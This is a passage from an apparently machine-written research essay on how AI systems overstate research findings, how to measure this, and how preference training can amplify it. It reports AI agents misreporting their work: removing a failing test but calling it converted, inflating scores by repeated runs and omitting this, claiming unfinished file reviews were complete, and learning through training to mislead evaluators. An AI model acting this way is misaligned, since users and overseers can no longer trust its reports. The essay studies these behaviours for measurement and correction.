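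The direction of a model's errors gives a little evidence about whether they are dishonest. A model that misread texts at random should understate findings about as often as it overstates them. LLaMA 3.3 broadened claims far more often than it narrowed them, which is hard to explain by random misreading. But it could have picked up a habit of writing in general terms from textbooks and encyclopedias, without any tendency to say what it represents as false.

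The objection is right about the word "honesty", because a high spin score doesn't show that the model misled anyone knowingly. It does show that the model's summaries are misleading in a particular way, which is reason enough to fix them.

### Belief and statement

Some AI researchers define dishonesty as a difference between what a model represents as true and what it says. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept. They treat a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its beliefs, which avoids the question of whether it has beliefs in the human sense.

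Their test has 1,500 examples. In each, one prompt pressures the model to make a false statement, for example in a press release. The researchers also ask the model about the same fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. Another model extracts the answers, and software checks whether the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief the model expressed without it. A model that states a mistaken belief is inaccurate but not dishonest.

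Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). A spin score mixes accuracy with honesty, because a model that gets better at interpreting confidence intervals will write fewer unsupported conclusions even if its honesty hasn't changed.

However, this test can't replace a spin score. Ren and colleagues deliberately excluded lies of omission, so reporting a true subgroup result in place of the main one would not count as a lie. They also built the intent to mislead into the scenarios by putting pressure on the model, rather than checking for that intent. Someone who asks for a plain summary applies no such pressure.

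### Evidence that could tell them apart

Researchers could apply the same method to summaries. Suppose a model summarizes the survey of retired teachers as "Gardening improves sleep". In a separate conversation, the researchers give it the abstract and ask whether the survey can show that gardening causes better sleep. If the model consistently answers yes, it has misread the study, but if it consistently answers no, it had the knowledge to write a better summary and didn't use it.

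Several results suggest that models can often recognize the spin and overstatement that affect their output, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for those errors. In tests by Yun and colleagues, even the models that were best at detecting spin rated treatments higher because of it. The models in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* rejected most of their own overstated claims when asked to check the papers separately.

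A gap between a model's summary and its answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the model lied. A tired editor may miss an error that they would correct at once if someone pointed to it, and we would call the editor careless. The model's answer shows what it can work out when asked, but it may not have used that knowledge when it wrote the summary.

A record of the model's reasoning at the time is better evidence of honesty. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs programs by itself) that was asked to update a set of software tests. Just before reporting to the user, it noted in its reasoning that it had removed one failing test, but its report misleadingly listed the tests as converted. Severe misrepresentation of success occurred in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions.

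A model's admission that it overstated a finding is not enough to show that it did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts with cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. It then compares the disputed claims with the agent's records, which is necessary because a model may concede a point merely to agree with the user. Researchers who ask a model whether its spun summaries overstate the findings should also ask about its faithful ones. If it admits to overstatement in 90% of the spun summaries and 60% of the faithful ones, its admissions do little to distinguish the two.

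A model's denial is no better as evidence of honesty. Ren and colleagues report that models acknowledged their lies when asked, but *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught five models cheating on cybersecurity tasks and that most of them would not admit it.

A further experiment could vary the model's incentive to overstate results. Researchers would give it the same abstract and request, but tell it either that the reader will reward an exciting summary or that the reader will check the summary against the data. If the model overstated more when promised a reward, but still answered separate questions about the study correctly, misreading could not explain the difference.

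### One spun abstract and two baselines

The breast cancer abstract shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Its authors conclude that treatment A was "at least as effective" as comparator B and offers patients an additional option, although the trial could not rule out that the cancer progressed up to 14% faster with A.

Here is how four invented summaries would fare.

| Summary | Against the source's claims | Against the evidence |
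|---|---|---|
| "Treatment A worked at least as well as B and gives patients another option." | Faithful | Overstated |
| "The trial did not show that either treatment delayed the cancer longer." | Understated | Faithful |
| "The authors call A at least as effective as B, but the trial did not establish this." | Faithful, with an added correction | Faithful |
| "Treatment A works better than B." | Overstated | Overstated |

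A score based only on the source's claims would reward the first summary for copying spin and penalize the second for removing it. Peters and Chin-Yee accept this consequence. Their standard suits an editor who wants to know what the authors argued, but a patient who asks about the same abstract probably wants to know whether the drug works.

A score based only on the evidence gives credit to a model that replaces a paper's conclusion with its own, even though the model may be wrong. OpenAI's o1 was wrong about two trials in Koechli and colleagues' test. Experts therefore have to decide what each study showed before anyone codes the summaries.

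The evidence the model received also matters. The breast cancer abstract contains the confidence interval and the p-value, so a careful model could have questioned the claim of equivalence. But it omits the death rates, so a model that saw only the abstract can't be blamed for leaving them out. Evaluators should score the summary against the text the model was given to judge the model, and against the whole study to judge what readers end up with. The difference between the two scores shows how much of the problem comes from giving models only abstracts.

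The third summary does well on both baselines because it separates what the authors claim from what the trial showed. It is longer than the others and takes more effort to read, but evaluators who use both baselines will at least not penalize it for being candid.

### Spin codes and tests of support

Developers more often check summaries by asking whether each claim has support in the source. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which presents one sentence at a time. A sentence passes only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* that about one claim in nine lacked support in the sources.

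A test of whether the source supports a summary overlaps with spin codes when the summary adds something. If the source says "was associated with" and the summary says "improves", a strict checker should reject the sentence. But *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) lists inferred causes and lost context among ambiguous cases, so these central examples of spin are also hard for tests of support.

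The methods disagree more sharply in other cases. The table applies both to sentences that a summary of the breast cancer abstract might contain.

| Sentence | Test of support | Spin codes |
|---|---|---|
| "The cancer took a median of 5.4 months to progress with A and 3.4 with B." | Passes | Spin, if the summary leaves out that the main result was nonsignificant |
| "A was at least as effective as B." | Passes, because the abstract contains it | Spin, judged against the evidence |
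| "Ask your doctor for A." | May pass, because it makes no factual claim | Inflated advice |
| "The researchers followed patients for a median of 26.8 months." | Fails, because the figure was 16.8 | No spin |

The sentence about median times is the hardest to catch, because each word is correct. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out that an omitted fact leaves no passage in the summary to check. Its method changes one fact in the source and measures whether this changes the probability a language model assigns to the same summary. If changing the p-value makes no difference, the summary probably didn't depend on it. However, the method performed much worse when the wording changed but the meaning did not, so it partly measures overlap in vocabulary.

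Evaluators can also score unsupported claims and selective reporting separately. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) did this for summaries of clinical trials by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful), the summaries averaged 1.55 for unsupported claims and 2.71 for selective reporting. A single score would have hidden this difference. The 2.71 is close to the top of the scale, though Williams interprets it as a sign that the models tended to present results favorably. Both averages are imprecise because they come from only 51 outputs, coded by one person.

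Williams also scored 1,800 summaries automatically by averaging the support for each sentence. An average can hide a serious fault. In a ten-sentence summary, one misleading conclusion can lower the average by at most a tenth, although it may be the only sentence the reader remembers.

### How a model could game the score

Any score that counts only overstatement rewards a model for claiming less. A model could get a perfect score under Peters and Chin-Yee's codes by reporting every result in the past tense and giving no advice. It could do the same under the causal codes by writing "was associated with" every time, even about a randomized trial that showed a drug prevents strokes. Under the 2010 classification, an unsupported conclusion drops from high to moderate spin if the writer adds that further trials are needed.

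The safest summary under all these rules would be something like "Researchers studied gardening and sleep in retired teachers", which overstates nothing but leaves out the result. Ren and colleagues faced the same problem in their test of lying, because a model that evades a question has not lied. They therefore published the shares of honest, evasive and lying answers separately. No model in their main comparison was clearly honest more than 46% of the time, which readers could not have learned from the rate of lies alone.

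Evaluators of summaries need to report overstatement and understatement separately, each as a share of the sources in which it was possible, because the two can cancel out in a net score, as they did for Claude 2.

Usefulness should be measured separately. One option is to give people only the summary and ask them what the researchers studied, what they found, how large the difference was and what remains uncertain. For the survey of teachers, a good answer would say that 20% of the gardeners and 33% of the others slept poorly, and that gardening may not be the cause. Readers of the empty summary couldn't give that answer, and neither could readers who missed the result because their summary had too many qualifications.

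### A minimal protocol

A fair test of whether one model overstates research more than another, or more than people do, needs at least these steps:

1. Choose studies whose design and results experts have already established. Include trials that succeeded, trials that failed and observational studies, as well as some spun and neutral pairs.
2. Ask each model for a plain summary for a named audience, without giving it a role or asking for something catchy. Record the model's version, its settings and whether it ran through an API or a chat website.
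3. Have people summarize the same texts for the same audience, at the same length and with the same instructions.
4. Mix the summaries, remove signs of who wrote them, and have two people independently code a random sample from each writer against both baselines. Publish agreement for each code as it stood before the coders discussed their answers.
5. Report overstatement, understatement and readers' answers to factual questions as separate results.
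6. In separate conversations, ask the models neutral questions about the same studies to find out which overstatements they could have recognized.

Trial registries are a practical source for the first step. Williams began with 15,546 completed trials that had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov, then drew a sample of 200 with complete records. A registry lists the primary outcome and results in set fields, so the experts don't have to rely on the abstract for them.

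Evaluators need human summaries for comparison because some overstatement may come from the task itself. Anyone who explains a trial to a fifth grader has to leave out most of the numbers. Peters and Chin-Yee used summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which are a good comparison for summaries written for doctors, but not for those written for patients or schoolchildren. A language model can code the remaining summaries for spin only after evaluators have measured its errors on each writer's work.

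The test must also be large enough. Suppose one model overstates 10% of studies and another 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, evaluators need this many summaries per model:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average, 0.15. The terms in the brackets are about 0.99 and 0.42. The square of their sum is about 1.99, and dividing by 0.01 gives about 199 summaries per model. To distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 15%, evaluators would need about 686 summaries per model.

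The 199 summaries should cover 199 different studies, since ten summaries of one abstract tend to repeat the same mistake. The formula is also meant for two unrelated sets of summaries. If both models summarize the same studies and tend to make mistakes on the same ones, a paired analysis needs fewer studies. For example, if both overstate the findings of the same 7% of studies, about 124 studies would be enough.

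Coding errors further increase the number of summaries needed. If two models overstate findings in 10% and 20% of their summaries, coders who catch 80% of overstatements and wrongly flag 10% of accurate summaries will flag 17% of the first model's summaries and 24% of the second's. This shrinks the gap from ten percentage points to seven, and detecting it takes about 521 summaries per model. Writing clearer coding rules may therefore save more time than it takes. Two coders who spend five minutes on each summary would need about 100 hours in total to code 199 summaries each from two models and a group of human writers.

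### When models report their own experiments

Models now run experiments and write up the results themselves, so there may be no human-written source to compare a report with. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours each of computing on specialized chips and asked them to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. It then compared their results with those of a recent human-devised method that neither model had seen.

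Neither model came close to the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. After Epoch AI adjusted for time and counted only the improvements within the task, the figure was 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Repeating runs inflates results for the same reason that testing many outcomes does. If a useless method gives results that vary at random around an average, the best of ten independent runs will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above that average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs in its report only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol did not mention them in its report.

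The reports also described the new methods in detail, even though the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already existed, or both. People who code clinical trial reports for spin would recognize this pattern, because the fault lies in what the writer selects and omits. A test that checked whether each sentence was supported could pass much of these write-ups.

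The evidence about honesty is stronger here than for any of the summaries, because the recorded reasoning of both models shows they recognized that the extra runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye leave open how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Whatever the explanation, the reports omitted something the models had correctly recognized.

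This was a single task, and the researchers knew which model had written each report. Evaluators would need many more experiments to estimate how often models overstate their own results. Some of those experiments should succeed, so that evaluators can also detect understatement. Each model should name its main measure before it starts. Evaluators should keep a complete log of its runs, and coders should compare the report with that log. Researchers could write reports from the same logs to provide a human baseline.

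Reading only the finished paper isn't enough to judge whether the work was honest. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes an assessment that found integrity problems in 84% of 135 AI-generated papers and highlighted the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares reports with logs on a larger scale, using a simpler task. The researchers asked 12 models to review collections of files, then checked the logs to see whether any content from each file had reached the model, a method that requires no judgment about intent. At least one file went unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the model claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap.

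The results also show why a score must count omissions. Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed too much in only 8 of 100 runs, the lowest rate of any model, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 36. But Grok did not disclose the gap in another 54 runs, whereas Opus had no such runs. Grok's reports were misleading in 76% of its incomplete runs, compared with 59% for Opus, the lowest rate. The rates for all 12 models may be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the five tasks to make thorough review difficult.

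Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Models that falsely claimed their review was complete missed 58% of these, compared with 32% for models that had opened every file. Models that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most, 77%. These models did poor work but reported it honestly, so a user would know to check the files again.

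## Why people spin results, and how preference training could reward the same thing

Researchers have proposed many reasons why people spin results, but the evidence for each is weak or mixed. The most common explanation is that journals, funders and readers reward impressive findings, so authors learn to make their findings look impressive. Preference training could have a similar effect on a language model, because it can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

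### The proposed causes of human spin

Authors whose trial found nothing may fear that journals will reject it. According to *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, up to half of all randomized trials have never been published, and trials with significant results are more likely to be. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed 480 economists descriptions of hypothetical studies. They randomly varied whether the main result was large and significant or close to zero, but kept the sample size and precision the same. The economists estimated that studies with a null result had a 14.1 percentage point lower chance of publication (95% CI 11.9 to 16.2), and also rated them as lower in quality and importance. Journal editors penalized null results about as much as PhD students did. But only 3.4% of the invited researchers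 took part, and they were predicting what journals would do with hypothetical studies.

*Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias* (van Lent, Overbeke and Out, 2014) found no clear preference for positive results in real decisions by medical journals. Of 472 reports of drug trials submitted to eight journals, the journals published 20.9% of those with positive results and 20.5% of those with negative results. After adjustment for features such as sample size, the odds ratio was 1.00 (95% CI 0.61 to 1.66), so a moderate preference in either direction remains possible.

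Equal acceptance rates for positive and negative trials don't show that editors treat them equally, as Senn, Berger and Roger (2012) point out in *Misunderstanding publication bias*. If editors demand more of negative trials and authors know it, authors will submit only their best negative trials. The journal can then accept equal shares of both kinds while still holding negative trials to a higher standard.

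Even a proven preference for positive results wouldn't show that authors spin their results because of it. The best evidence for that link comes from Chiu and colleagues, who found that a nonsignificant primary outcome was the only factor linked to more spin in several studies. That finding fits the idea that authors spin to meet the preference, but coders also have more to look for in such trials, because much of the definition of spin concerns nonsignificant results.

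Funding is the factor that researchers have examined most often. When Chiu and colleagues pooled seven reports covering 1,110 studies, spin was about as common with industry sponsorship as without it (risk ratio 1.08, 95% CI 0.87 to 1.34). Results from single fields conflict:

- In *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials*, which covers hip and knee replacement, 22 of 23 industry-funded studies contained spin, compared with 16 of 21 with not-for-profit funding.
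- In *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology*, the odds of spin were about five times as high in trials *without* for-profit funding (95% CI 1.2 to 22).
- Tier and colleagues found no significant link between spin and either funding or conflicts of interest in physiotherapy trials.

Commercial interest matters more clearly when a company or trade group writes the text. *Press Releases Issued by Supplements Industry Organisations and Non-Industry Organisations* (Wang, Gamble and colleagues, 2014) compared responses to the same 46 studies of dietary supplements. All 53 industry responses contained spin, compared with 51 of 92 (55%) from journals, government institutes and news outlets. The industry mostly dismissed unfavorable findings and was no more likely than the others to hype favorable ones. Some commercial spin is plainly deliberate. Chiu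 and colleagues quote an internal email about a drug company's data in which the writer asks how to "make it sound better than it looks on the graphs".

Bratton and colleagues believe that most exaggerations in press releases are unintentional and come from the desire to be "impactful, clear and accessible". Their close work with press officers makes this an informed opinion, but nobody has measured how often it is true.

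Authors also compete for attention. *Published patterns of spin in biomedical literature* presents the hypothesis that spin makes a paper more attractive to publish and cite. The evidence so far doesn't support it. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* found no relation between spin and citations or the journal's impact factor, although 95% of the trials contained actual or potential spin, so there were few trials without it for comparison. *Assessment of “Spin” in the abstracts of systematic reviews* found no significant link between spin and citations among 54 surgical reviews. Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more news coverage either. Authors may still exaggerate if they wrongly believe that it attracts attention.

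Finally, some spin is error. *Spin in dental publications* lists ignorance as a possible cause, along with money, unconscious bias and the wish to make an impact. In a second experiment by Chopra and colleagues, PhD students and early-career researchers judged null results much less precise than significant ones, although the stated precision was the same. Researchers who make that mistake may sincerely believe that their failed trial was too imprecise to show a benefit. Tier and colleagues found less spin in higher-quality trials, perhaps because skilled teams make fewer errors, though they may also be under less pressure.

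Chiu and colleagues conclude that very little evidence ties spin to particular kinds of authors or studies, and suggest studying the culture and structure of research instead. If nearly all authors feel the same pressure to publish positive results, comparing authors can't show its effect. Researchers would have to change the pressure, for example by having some journals accept studies before the results are known, and see whether spin declines.

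### How preference training works

Preference training begins with a model that can already write passable answers, which developers call the reference or starting model. In the standard method, described by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, training then has three steps:

1. The starting model writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices.
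2. A reward model learns to give each answer a score, called its reward, so that the differences between scores predict people's choices.
3. The developers adjust the language model to write answers with higher rewards, but subtract a penalty as it drifts from the starting model.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two rewards into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

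P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards. If they are equal, the probability is 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between them, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it. If people choose A with probability p, rearranging the formula gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

In the third step, the developers train the model to maximize the average reward minus a penalty, which is β (beta) times the model's drift from its starting version. They usually measure drift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two versions give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities differ more. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward strange text that was absent from the reward model's training data and that the reward model scores too highly.

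This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the starting model and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to develop a method that trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. In theory, it has the same optimum.

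### A worked example

Suppose that when the starting model summarizes the survey of retired teachers, 10% of its summaries are bold, such as "Gardening improves sleep", and 90% are cautious. Raters who see one of each choose the bold summary 60% of the time.

The reward gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.405. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a bold summary by e^(0.405/0.1) = 1.5^10, or about 58. The odds rise from 10 to 90, or 0.11, to about 6.4, so bold summaries go from 10% of the total to about 86.5%, although four raters in ten preferred the cautious one.

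The next table shows the share of bold summaries after training for other preferences and penalty weights. The starting share is always 10%.

| Raters choose the bold summary | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 8.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 51% | 10.4% | 14.2% | 19.8% |
| 55% | 12.0% | 45.3% | 86.0% |
| 60% | 14.3% | 86.5% | 99.7% |

Penalty weights of 0.1 and 0.05 are realistic. Developers typically use values from 0.01 to 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). With no penalty, even a 51% preference would lead the model to give the majority's answer every time, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out.

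Amplification can also help. If raters choose the more accurate summary only 60% of the time because the comparison is hard, amplifying their preference can produce a model that writes accurate summaries nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues note that giving extra weight to the majority can filter out random errors. The first row of the table shows that a slight preference for caution would nearly eliminate bold summaries.

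### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that the two kinds of summary differ only in boldness, that the reward model learns the 60% preference exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice. Real summaries also differ in length, clarity and accuracy. If the bold ones contain more errors that raters notice, the reward gap could shrink or reverse.

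In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out more general conditions. They studied models' tendency to agree with users' false beliefs, but their central result applies to any behavior. Training makes a behavior more common only if the answers that show it tend to have higher rewards, after the exponential weighting in the formula for the optimum. The starting model also matters. If one summary in 1,000 is bold at first, the same 58-fold increase in the odds raises the share to only 5.5%.

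Shapira and colleagues also show that raters can favor a behavior in most comparisons without giving it a higher average reward, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters choose nine out of ten bold summaries over cautious ones 60% of the time, but choose the tenth, which contains an obvious falsehood, only 1% of the time. The bold summaries still win 54% of comparisons, but their average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of the cautious ones, so very light training would make them slightly less common.

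At a penalty weight of 0.1, however, training would nearly eliminate the obvious falsehoods but make other bold summaries much more common. Bold summaries' total share would rise from 10% to about 85%. Raters who catch only crude exaggeration may therefore produce a model that exaggerates more subtly.

Developers also have reason to stop before the optimum. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavier training people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores and people's preferences moved in opposite directions. If training stops early, the model will amplify the raters' leaning less than the formula predicts, and too much training may introduce faults that the raters never favored. The formula is therefore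 a guide to the direction of the change more than to its size.

### How the two systems compare

A journal editor usually has to judge a manuscript without seeing the full trial record, and a rater may see only the summary. In both cases, the writer benefits from making a good impression, whether or not the evidence justifies it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this problem mathematically. In its main example, an AI system installs software and can hide error messages from the person who rates its work. If the person takes a clean log as a sign of success, training rewards the system for hiding errors. Lang and colleagues proved that when raters see only part of what happened, training can favor a system that looks better than it is, wastes effort on making a good impression, or does both. A summary that leaves out a nonsignificant primary outcome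 resembles a log with its errors hidden. Raters could correct for such omissions if they knew exactly how the system tended to behave, just as a reader who knows how often abstracts contain spin can discount a confident conclusion.

A researcher may spin a result to get a job or a grant, but a language model has no career, and training can change its habits without it wanting anything. In that respect, preference training is more like a profession where those who happen to write boldly get published and stay than like an author deciding to exaggerate. Spin could become more common in such a profession even if every author were sincere.

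Raters can also have better information than most readers. Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to write down what they took each summary to mean before showing them the original Reddit post. Raters could then compare their first impression with the source, which helps to expose misleading wording. But a Reddit post takes a minute to read, while checking a summary of a clinical trial takes much longer and requires some knowledge of statistics. A rater who has only the trial's abstract also can't detect a result that was left out of it.

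The instructions given to raters can also encourage spin. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary and told raters to give more weight to those near the top. Clarity, which included being "reader-friendly", came second and accuracy third. This order was reasonable for Reddit posts, but in a summary of research it could favor "Gardening improves sleep" over a sentence with the necessary qualifiers. Training would then reward clarity at the expense of accuracy, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that press officers' wish to be clear has a similar effect.

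A developer can change such rules much more easily than thousands of journals can. It could put accuracy first, hire raters with statistical training or subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every overstated summary. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that prevents an increase in unwanted agreement. In the worked example, the same reasoning gives a penalty of 0.405, which cancels the raters' preference and leaves the share of bold summaries at 10%. The developer would need software that reliably recognizes overstatement. If the software misses some kinds of exaggeration, the model may learn to use them.

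### Predictions and rival explanations

If preference training causes overstatement, raters should prefer overstated summaries to accurate ones of the same length and clarity, especially when they can't check the source. Reward models should also score the overstated summaries higher. A model should overstate more after preference training than before it, and less if the raters favor caution. If any of these predictions failed, that would count against the explanation, at least for the model and raters tested.

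At least three other processes could produce the same summaries, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | How it produces overstatement | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Raters favor bold summaries, and training amplifies this | Overstatement rises during preference training and depends on the raters |
| Imitation | The model copies overstated papers, press releases and news | Overstatement is already present before preference training |
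| Compression | The model drops qualifiers to save space | Overstatement falls when the summary can be longer |
| Misreading | The model misunderstands the study | The model also gives wrong answers to direct questions about the study |

Imitation is a strong alternative explanation for spin in models' summaries, because models learn from so much overstated text. Across the research that Chiu and colleagues reviewed, the median rate of spin was 57% in abstracts of clinical trials and 31% in those of observational studies. Stiennon and colleagues point out that training a model to predict human writing encourages it to reproduce bad examples as well as good ones. Preference training can correct this. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but not repeat half the time. If raters recognize and dislike overstatement,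 preference training will reduce the overstatement that the model learned by imitation.

Shortening a text can overstate a finding even without a preference for bold claims. Cutting "among retired teachers in one city" from a sentence saves six words and makes the claim much broader. Preference training may counteract this, because Stiennon and colleagues' reward model favored longer summaries, which have more room for qualifiers. But shortening doesn't easily explain why a model would change "was associated with" to "significantly lowers", since this saves only one word.

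Misreading is a weaker alternative explanation for overstated summaries, because models can often recognize overstatement when asked about it directly. But raters who can't tell a misreading from a correct summary may reward the misreading, so preference training could make such mistakes more common.

These explanations can all be partly right. The formula for the optimum multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. Imitation, compression and misreading could account for an initial 10% share of bold summaries, and preference training could then raise that share. To separate the causes, researchers need to compare the same model before and after preference training, using the same studies and summaries of the same length.

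## Experiments on preference training and overstatement

Researchers have tested models before and after preference training on tasks such as answering questions, writing programs and helping shoppers, and found that the models misled people more often after the training. Other researchers have measured what raters and reward models favor. The training experiments show that preference training can cause overstatement, but none of them used summaries of research, so they don't show how much of the overstatement in chatbots' summaries it explains.

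### What raters favor

The earliest evidence concerns models that are now long out of date. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers read news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models. One group scored each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, and a separate group checked for ten types of error. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered the overall score, but by much less than a refusal to answer did. Training a model on scores like these therefore rewards faithfulness to the source fairly little.

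Hosking and colleagues then varied the tone with hidden instructions that told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound cautious and uncertain. The researchers also checked a sample of the texts to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers underestimated factual errors most in the assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts with the normal tone, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality (0.68), but perhaps good texts seem more assertive because they are good.

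In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four sets of preference data, including one that compares summaries, for phrases that express doubt or certainty. Phrases expressing doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Phrases expressing certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The raters therefore slightly preferred plain statements to texts with either kind of phrase.

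Even a mild dislike of doubt could encourage spin, because overstated summaries often make plain statements, such as "Gardening improves sleep", and seldom contain words like "definitely". In another part of the study, 25 people decided whether to rely on an assistant's answers to difficult trivia questions. They relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers marked as certain. If readers treat summaries the same way, dropping a qualifier makes a claim sound as sure as adding "I'm certain".

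However, a phrase like "I'm not sure, but maybe" expresses doubt about the writer's own knowledge, while "was associated with" and "among retired teachers in one city" describe the research being summarized. A rater who wants to know the capital of Mauritania has good reason to dislike the first kind of caution, but might welcome the second kind in a medical summary. Neither study tested the two kinds separately.

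### What reward models favor

A reward model can magnify a slight preference among raters. Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model trained on human preference data. It gave an average score of 4.03 to plain openings such as "It's", 0.82 to openings that expressed certainty and −1.86 to those that expressed doubt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and doubtful openings implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, but their actual preference was slight. The test scored the openings alone, so the scores for complete responses may differ much less.

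Reward models can also favor qualities that people don't. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write two answers to each of 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing. One answer made a few specific claims and the other made many broad, vague ones. Three people judged each pair. On average, the choices of four reward models differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs, and the models chose the vague answer much more often than people did.

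The researchers traced such errors partly to patterns in the reward models' training data. For example, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn from a difference that small to treat jargon as a sign of quality. Across the study's five features, which also included length, list formatting and flattery, the amount of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. Some overstatement could therefore come from the reward model even if the raters never wanted it, and telling raters to value accuracy might not fix that.

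Vagueness differs from overgeneralization, though. Both the study's example of a specific answer, "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat", and the vague "Exercise helps with weight" are generics.

The newest test, in *One Bias After Another* by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), covers five reward models, including the one that led a major leaderboard. The models scored right and wrong answers to questions on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Some answers were direct, and others began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged. Hedging the right answer also reduced, by an average of 22.6%, how often they scored it above a wrong one. This hedge again concerns the writer's knowledge, so the result shows that recent reward models still have the bias, but it does not show that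 they penalize "was associated with".

Fein and colleagues also found that several recent reward models penalize length. These models chose correct solutions to math problems less often when the solutions averaged 477 words than when they averaged 171. Developers had selected the training data to stop reward models from favoring long answers, and apparently overcorrected. Such a penalty could lead a language model to cut qualifiers from its summaries of research.

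### What training changes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the training experiment closest to summarizing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

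The researchers trained small models of about 7 billion parameters. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one built from people's judgments of similar arguments and one from general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked code.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
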